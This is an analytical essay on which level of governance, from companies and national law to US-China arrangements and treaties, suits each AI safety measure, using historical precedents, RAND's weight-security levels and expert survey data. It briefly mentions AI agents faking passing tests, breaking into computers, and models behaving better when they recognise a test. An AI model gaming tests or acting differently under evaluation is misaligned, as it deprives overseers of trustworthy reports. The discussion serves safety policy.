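In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, had 125 parties and took 91 months to produce a 38% cut. If AI negotiations had taken that long and ended in December 2026, they would have started in May 2019, three and a half years before the release of ChatGPT, and the negotiators would have been writing rules for a technology that none of them had seen.

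Cihon and colleagues expect international agreement on AI to be hard to reach, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know much more than governments. Both conditions make agreements on new technology take longer.

Large agreements also tend to be weak. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change knew that the US Senate would probably reject binding targets, so they let each country set its own and created few legal obligations. This allowed the American president to join without the Senate's approval. Every other member accepted a weaker treaty to include the United States, which later left.

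A single rule also makes it harder to learn which rules work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) lists such learning among the traditional arguments for letting regions govern themselves. For example, New York will require AI developers to report critical incidents much sooner than California does. In a few years, officials may be able to compare the two states and see whether the shorter deadline brings earlier warnings or only rushed, useless reports. They could not make that comparison if a treaty had set one deadline for everyone.

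The effect on power is less clear. One central body gives companies a single place to lobby, and Cihon and colleagues point to undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But scattered bodies favor large states and companies, which can afford to send experts to every meeting when small countries and charities can't. Scattered bodies may also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with HFCs, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. No authority was responsible for both problems, and governments took almost thirty years to agree to reduce the use of HFCs.

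Waiting for a global agreement can also become an excuse for not acting. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The senators reasonably worried that emissions would move to countries without limits. But the United States could have cut some of its emissions cheaply without a treaty, and after the vote anyone who opposed those cuts could point to China and India. A developer that says it will improve its security once its competitors have to do the same is using the same excuse, because better security protects its models whatever its competitors do.

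### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without human intervention. In 2013, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They held a four-day meeting of experts in May 2014, according to the UN disarmament office's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

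Twelve years later, governments were still discussing whether to begin negotiations. In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work with a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called "significantly watered down". On 21 November the members agreed to develop rules within two years, but left open whether these would be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Some formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, and on the last night diplomats argued for hours over a few words.

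The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, who wanted treaty negotiations, as saying "Diplomats are very slow." Activists say that armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike targets by themselves.

Governments were right to seek an international agreement on these weapons. A useful rule has to include the countries that build them, including the United States and Russia, and only an agreement between rival states can bind both. The consensus rule caused much of the damage by giving every member a veto. Alexander Hamilton warned in 1787 that such vetoes lead to "tedious delays; continual negotiation and intrigue; contemptible compromises of the public good".

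Governments have got around such a veto before. When the same convention produced only weak rules on landmines in 1996, the countries that wanted a ban negotiated one outside it in little more than a year. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. Some observers now want to do the same for autonomous weapons. Their treaty would probably be stricter than anything the convention can produce, but it would bind few of the largest arms producers. Cihon and colleagues describe a compromise in which subjects such as testing standards, liability and limits on use each get a separate treaty, so that a major power could sign one without accepting the others.

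The thirteen years were not entirely lost, because the American military has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, requiring human judgement over the use of force. The loss from the delay therefore lies somewhere between the two columns of the earlier table. But a government can change its own policy whenever it likes, and the policy doesn't protect its army from an enemy that has none.

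### Which mistakes can be undone

If governments choose too low a level, they can often move up later. Many regional and bilateral trade agreements grew together into the World Trade Organization, although this took decades. Moving down is harder. An international body has staff, a budget and members that benefit from it, and a failing one may block better proposals simply because it already covers the subject. If a prominent global AI institution failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in later, better plans. Cihon and colleagues conclude that locking in a bad central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether the existing bodies fill the gaps between them before deciding to centralise.

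Early choices also last because later negotiators copy them. Negotiators based the Montreal Protocol's system of targets and deadlines on an older treaty on air pollution, later negotiators reused it in the Kyoto Protocol, and most countries still use it in their pledges under the Paris Agreement. The system has worked less well for fossil fuels than it did for ozone-destroying chemicals.

Negotiators can make a treaty easier to correct by giving it an expiry date, planning regular renegotiations or letting members add new parts. But an expiry date is risky in a treaty that requires restraint. If everyone knows that limits on AI training will end in 2032, each side has a reason to stockpile chips in 2031. Ending the treaty only when a condition is met can also cause problems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that limits should end only after the world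 sets up a joint, closely monitored AI project. If a particular state had to take part in that project, it could keep the limits in force for everyone by staying out.

The argument so far favours starting at a low level, but some choices made there are also permanent. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall them if its government later decides that it should have asked first. The most important consideration is whether people can repair the harm done while the level is wrong. A badly chosen deadline for incident reports creates some extra paperwork until somebody changes it, but a later treaty can't undo the deaths if a release leads to an epidemic.

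### Harms that allow no second attempt

The rule of starting at the lowest level that works is called *subsidiarity*, and it has a long history in law and political thought. Under the 1992 treaty that created the European Union, the Union must pass two tests before it may act: its members cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves, and the Union can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". A limit on the pace of AI development that also restrained China would probably pass both tests at the international level, while a requirement to filter one chatbot's answers would fail the first. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle in International Law* explains that the principle puts the burden of argument on those who want to centralise.

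For most problems, it is sensible to start by giving the task to a company or a country. If it turns out to be unable to cope, others can see the failure and move the task to a higher level. But this only works if people survive the failure.

We can make the point with a simple comparison. Let q be the chance that the lower level turns out to be inadequate and H the harm that happens before anyone can correct the mistake. Let C be the cost of starting at the higher level when the lower one would have been enough, including delay and badly fitting rules. If the higher level would have prevented the harm, starting low is the better bet only when qH is less than (1 − q)C, or

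q < C/(C + H).

If choosing too low a level would do as much harm as choosing too high a level, it makes sense to start low unless the lower level is more likely than not to fail. If choosing too low would do nine times as much harm, the lower level's chance of failure has to be below 10%. If it would do 999 times as much, the chance has to be below 0.1%, and nobody can claim that much confidence in a voluntary safety policy. The higher level may fail too, but even if it had only one chance in ten of preventing the harm, the 0.1% limit would rise only to about 1%.

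As the possible harm grows, the burden of argument should therefore shift towards those who think a lower level is enough. They could use evidence from near misses, simulated attacks and audits, though it will never be complete. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof leaves people exposed to harm.

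Governments have handled one such danger by giving an international body a narrow task. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus infected and killed a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, where a laboratory was studying it. Countries then destroyed their stocks or sent them away, until only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially held the virus. The World Health Organization inspects both. Every other dangerous germ stayed under national law, so governments didn't have to agree on a world system for laboratories before dealing with the one they feared most. The arrangement has not been perfect, as workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington in 2014.

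An AI agreement could be narrow in the same way, covering the largest training runs and leaving reliability, privacy and most kinds of misuse to lower levels. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which asks whether AI systems should ever hold governing authority, notes that subsidiarity supports moving a task to a higher level when existing institutions clearly cannot handle it. It is then hard to limit how much authority moves with the task. The EU treaty has a separate rule for this, which forbids the Union from doing more than its aims require. People may also prefer to govern themselves even where a higher authority would be more efficient, so they can lose something they value when a task moves up.

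The strongest objection to shifting the burden is that anyone who wants power can justify it by describing a catastrophe. A world authority that controlled all advanced computing might be an irreversible mistake, and the experts in the 2026 survey thought the concentration of power had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with practical precautions. So the calculation has to include irreversible harm on both sides. Much depends on who may declare an emergency, a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about pandemics. Members could reserve this power for themselves and make any emergency measure lapse unless most of them vote to renew it. That would protect them from a permanent emergency, but keeping a measure in place would require winning every renewal vote for as long as the danger lasted.

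## Safety measures sorted by the level they need

The World Health Organization inspects the two official stocks of smallpox, while national authorities oversee other dangerous germs. We can divide AI safety measures in a similar way by applying the ordered test to each one, starting with who bears the harm and ending with the lowest level that covers everyone who matters. The answers depend on facts that may change, so it helps to state in advance what finding would overturn each one.

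### Testing and aligning one's own models

Most alignment failures hurt a developer's own customers, as when an agent fakes a passing test, though the break-ins of 2026 hurt people who weren't customers. In both cases, a model's behaviour depends mainly on the company that trained it. Anthropic can make Claude more honest even if a competitor neglects honesty in its own models. Gray Swan's cheating rates, which ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% for models from one country, are consistent with this, even if safety effort doesn't explain the whole spread.

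A developer can also run far more tests than most outsiders. If a model does something dangerous with probability p on each task, the chance of seeing no dangerous act in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean runs a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be close to one in a thousand, which would produce about 1,000 dangerous acts a day if customers gave the model a million tasks a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean runs, and the result holds only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the model doesn't behave better because it recognises a test.

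The weak point is that the company judges itself. A developer that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to read an ambiguous result favourably. Anthropic now requires outside experts to review its Risk Reports in some circumstances. They see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment of the company's reasoning. Anthropic promises to appoint people who know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest. But Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, and when it announced the rule in February 2026, it said that none of its models yet required such a review. A legislature could instead let a regulator choose the reviewers and pay them from a fee charged to all developers.

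So the company does the work, the state makes sure that somebody independent checks it, and neither needs another country's consent. This would change if alignment turned out to make models much slower or less capable, because careful developers would then fall behind and testing would raise the same problems as pacing. Researchers could measure this effect by training two copies of a model, one with a given alignment method and one without, and comparing what they can do. The conclusion would also change if a single misaligned model could cause a global catastrophe however well the others behaved, because rules would then have to cover every developer able to build such a model, including those in China.

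### Securing model weights

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes 38 ways to steal a model, ranging from attacks on software to bribing employees. It defines five security levels, or SLs, by the attackers that each should probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | one person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | one person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
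| SL3 | criminal syndicates and company insiders | ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | leading state hackers on an ordinary operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are unevenly spaced. An attacker at the top level can spend a hundred times as much as one at the level below, and may know of unpublished flaws in chips and software.

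For SL5, RAND recommends keeping the weights on isolated networks, building special hardware that lets people use a model without copying it, and physically limiting how much data can leave. Limiting outgoing data works because weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. At 1 megabit a second, copying it would take 93 days, giving guards time to notice. The slower connection could still carry about 31 four-kilobyte answers a second, or roughly 2.7 million a day. That is plenty for a research team but far too few for a popular chatbot, so a developer would have to choose between this protection and serving many customers.

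RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 because some of the necessary equipment did not exist and because a company lacks powers that a state has. An intelligence agency may know which hackers are preparing an attack. It can also investigate a job applicant's foreign contacts and check whether a supplier has tampered with a component. Even a company with excellent security engineers may have no way of learning these things. The drawback of state help is that officials who guard a company's most valuable asset also gain influence over the company.

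A developer whose model is stolen loses an expensive asset and perhaps its lead, so it already has a reason to pay for protection. But if the thief uses the model to attack other people, those people suffer most of the harm, and the developer will probably spend less on security than they would want. A thief who can choose among three equally capable models will target the least protected one. Strong security at the other two developers still protects their secrets, but it doesn't stop the thief from getting a model that capable. Every frontier developer therefore has to meet a minimum standard of security.

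Companies can protect themselves against ordinary criminals on their own, but they need the state's help to defend against other states' best hackers. National law can also set minimum security standards for American developers.

A government could test this verdict by having its own hackers try to steal a model under realistic conditions. If the hackers repeatedly failed, companies would need less help than RAND expected. If rivals could catch up just as quickly through distillation and their own research, stealing the weights would gain them little, and the money for security might be better spent elsewhere.

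### Evaluation methods and standards

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task on 5% of its attempts. An institute that gives it one attempt will usually record a failure, while an institute that gives it ten will see at least one success 40% of the time. Their published results may appear to contradict each other even though both are honest. A common testing method is a coordination good because everyone who relies on the tests gains when testers follow the same procedure, and each tester gives up very little by following it.

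A company can publish its own tests, but it has to work with others to make its results comparable with theirs. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already tried a joint test on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, partly to learn why different testers get different results.

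Members ran further exercises in 2025, testing models in several languages and checking whether AI agents leak private data or assist with fraud and hacking. A broad membership helps here because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Kiswahili, and an American laboratory may not notice. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. As its name suggests, the network compares and improves tests, but it can't require developers to run them or to delay a model that fails.

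China isn't a member, but rivals can cooperate on testing too. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the November summit in Shenzhen that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A government that used a worse testing method than it had agreed to would mostly deceive itself.

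A forum is therefore enough while test results only inform people. Once failing a test delays a product, the standard needs enforcement, which national law can provide for domestic developers. To tell when enforcement is needed, we could look for models that passed in one country and failed in another because the developer had picked the tester, or count how often developers released a model on schedule after a bad result.

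### Sharing safety research

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, so that it could pursue goals that are hard to write down. Five years later, a version of the method helped turn a text-predicting model into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. The method made models both better behaved and much more useful, and nobody could have shared these effects separately.

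This is one reason why governments hesitate to let their scientists work on safety with a rival's. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues, argues that the danger varies from one area of research to another. The paper judges an area by three things:

- *Capabilities.* Could the work make AI more dangerous, or help the rival catch up?
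- *Secrets.* Would the partners have to reveal sensitive information, such as how a model works or where a country is vulnerable?
- *Openings for harm.* Could a partner use the project to do damage, for example by planting a flaw in shared software?

Bucknall and colleagues think verification and shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for managing a risk, are especially suitable for joint work. A method for verifying how somebody uses their chips doesn't make a model any smarter. Both sides also have to trust the method, which is more likely if they built it together. Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about joint work on evaluations and on the technical infrastructure around AI systems. For instance, a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to contain dangerous questions, and it reveals which threats worry the people who wrote it.

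That caution applies to the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described. The two governments could tell each other how many attempts a tester should allow, or who signs off on the result, without sharing the test questions.

An older example of this kind of selective sharing dates from the early 1960s, when the United States began fitting electronic locks to its nuclear weapons so that nobody could use them without authorisation. American officials talked openly about the general idea, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would build its own locks. An accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans, and the locks didn't make Soviet bombs more powerful.

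Once one group solves a safety problem, others can use the solution, so one government can fund much of the research that companies neglect. Scientists from rival countries can work together without a treaty, but they need both governments' permission because export controls and security rules may otherwise stop them. Whether to share a particular method depends on how much it adds to a model's abilities. A laboratory can measure this before publication by applying the method to a model and repeating its standard tests. If the abilities rise sharply, the laboratory might share the method only with developers that have agreed to the same safeguards.

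### Incident reporting and emergency contact

When an AI agent breaks into someone's computers, the victim needs to know quickly, and other developers need to know eventually so that they can avoid the same mistake. The developer can tell both on its own. OpenAI needed no law or treaty to warn Australia promptly about the Medicare breach. But prompt reporting exposes a company to lawsuits and bad publicity that it might avoid by keeping quiet, so each developer has some reason to leave the reporting to others, even though everyone learns from each report.

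National law can correct this with deadlines and fines, but only within a country's borders. The United States and China began to address that gap in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks that month (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After Trump and Xi's summit in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI".

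The vagueness about what counts as an incident matters more. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a Chinese social-media account linked to the state broadcaster (玉渊谭天), sets out what the November round might cover. The two sides would first have to agree on what a major risk is and which kinds of behaviour mean a model is seriously out of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The post also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could begin cooperating with China before Washington does.

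It isn't clear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI. Bessent described the results to CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the agreement on military decisions but no session of the dialogue. On 24 November, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month. No public account of a session seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have met quietly, held the talks as part of the summit, or delayed the round.

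Even this much agreement is striking, because the two governments were otherwise at odds over AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

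Rivals can agree on a communication channel sooner than on limits because a channel doesn't require either side to slow its research, admit inspectors or trust the other to hold back. Both sides can also gain from using it. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might suspect an attack by the American government. Both governments would want Washington to explain what happened before Beijing responded.

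During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ways to communicate in an emergency before they agreed to limit their long-range missiles. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one important message from Moscow. The two governments set up a direct line the next year, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any nuclear accident that risked starting a war. They agreed to the missile limits in 1972.

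The other side must still be able to believe the messages sent through a channel. Suppose nine in ten break-ins by American agents are accidents and the rest are deliberate. If the United States reports every accident and also falsely reports half of its deliberate attacks as accidents, about 95% of its alerts are true. If it falsely reports all of them as accidents, China learns nothing from an alert that it didn't already assume. Technical records of what the agent did would make it easier to tell an honest alert from a false one, but companies prefer to keep such records private.

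A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At the September summit, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which ABC News reported alongside the AI channel. Evidently both think the existing links are too weak.

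National law is enough for reporting incidents within a country, but urgent alerts between rival states need an arrangement between them, though not a full treaty. The next real incident will provide the best evidence of whether this is enough. Until then, the rival governments could hold drills and record how long an alert takes to reach someone with the authority to act. If alerts came late or not at all because governments were hiding embarrassing failures, the channel would need penalties and independent checks, which are much harder to negotiate.

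### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also reports 272 experts' judgments about who should deal with each of 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Apart from one question about their top concerns, they rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

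For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actors from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, scored as one group, received a median of 4 or 5 for most of the risks. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3. On a separate scale for vulnerability, the public received 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while developers of general-purpose AI typically received 3 or 4.

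This largely matches how this section sorts testing, alignment and misuse safeguards, where the developer does most of the work and a government checks it. The experts agreed most about developers' responsibility for malicious use and for the safety of AI systems themselves. The public's low responsibility and high vulnerability reflect a familiar externality, in which some of the harm falls on people who didn't create the risk.

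The study is less helpful for choosing between national law and an international agreement, because it would put a city regulator and a world treaty body in the same group. The paper says that weapons, disinformation and competition between developers cross borders and may need international coordination, but this is its authors' interpretation, which the experts did not rate. The responsibility score also combines who has a duty to act, who is able to, and whose failure would cause the harm. A single score can't show that a company may have a duty to stop racing but be unable to do so alone.

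The experts disagree with the sorting about one group, infrastructure providers, which supply chips, data centres or data. They gave these companies comparatively little responsibility, yet nearly every plan for checking an agreement on pacing depends on chipmakers and data centres. Both views can be right, because a chipmaker may deserve little blame for what its customers build, and monitoring those customers through the chipmaker may still be easiest. Some of the experts also objected that the category mixes companies that sell computing power with companies that sell data.

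The experts also estimated how far "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts by companies and governments would lower the risks. With such efforts, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers or states within five years fell from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops. They may consider racing easier to control than the case for a treaty suggests. But the question didn't specify any policies, so one expert may have imagined company audits and another an agreement with China. The sample was also limited, since about 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

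### The verdicts side by side

The table also includes misuse safeguards and pacing, based on the earlier evidence about open-weight models and how far apart developers are. It splits several measures in two because the easier part of each needs a lower level than the harder part.

| Measure | Who bears the harm | How contributions add up | What a company can do alone | Lowest level that works | What would change the verdict |
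|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and aligning one's own models | customers first, sometimes outsiders | each developer's care counts for its own model | most of the work | company, with outside checks required by national law | alignment makes models much less competitive, or one bad model can cause a global catastrophe |
| Securing weights against criminals | the developer, and victims of the stolen model | among equally capable models, the least protected | SL3, at a cost | company, with a legal minimum | companies keep losing weights to ordinary criminals |
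| Securing weights against the most capable states | the same, and the developer's country | the same | part of SL4 and SL5 | state, working with developers | companies withstand realistic attacks alone, or rivals catch up as fast without theft |
| Evaluation methods | everyone who relies on the results | many contribute, then all follow one method | publish its own tests | industry body or a network of institutes | developers pick lenient testers because failing is expensive |
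| Sharing safety research | everyone exposed to unsafe models | one discovery can serve all | publish | company, with public funding; both governments' permission for joint work by rivals | the method greatly increases what models can do |
| Reporting incidents at home | victims, and developers that could have learned | each report adds something | report promptly | national law | voluntary reports prove as fast and complete as required ones |
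| Emergency alerts between rivals | people in both countries | both sides must send and answer | warn the victim directly | arrangement between rival states, short of a treaty | governments hide incidents or send false alerts |
| Misuse safeguards while no unguarded model is as capable | outsiders | the leaders' care counts | most of the work | company, with a legal minimum | open-weight models catch up sooner than expected |
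| Misuse safeguards once such a model exists | outsiders | the least careful capable developer | protect its own product and help defenders | national law and better defences; agreement between rivals where defence is too weak | defences reach people before the ability spreads |
| Pacing for a few months | everyone | the time gained can't exceed the lead over whoever carries on | gain a short delay if it is in front | company for a very short delay, otherwise national law | competitors follow a lone pause, or overtake it at once |
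| Pacing for years | everyone | every developer near the frontier must hold back | very little | agreement between the United States and China that also deals with outsiders | a year of extra safety work proves enough, or the American lead grows much longer |
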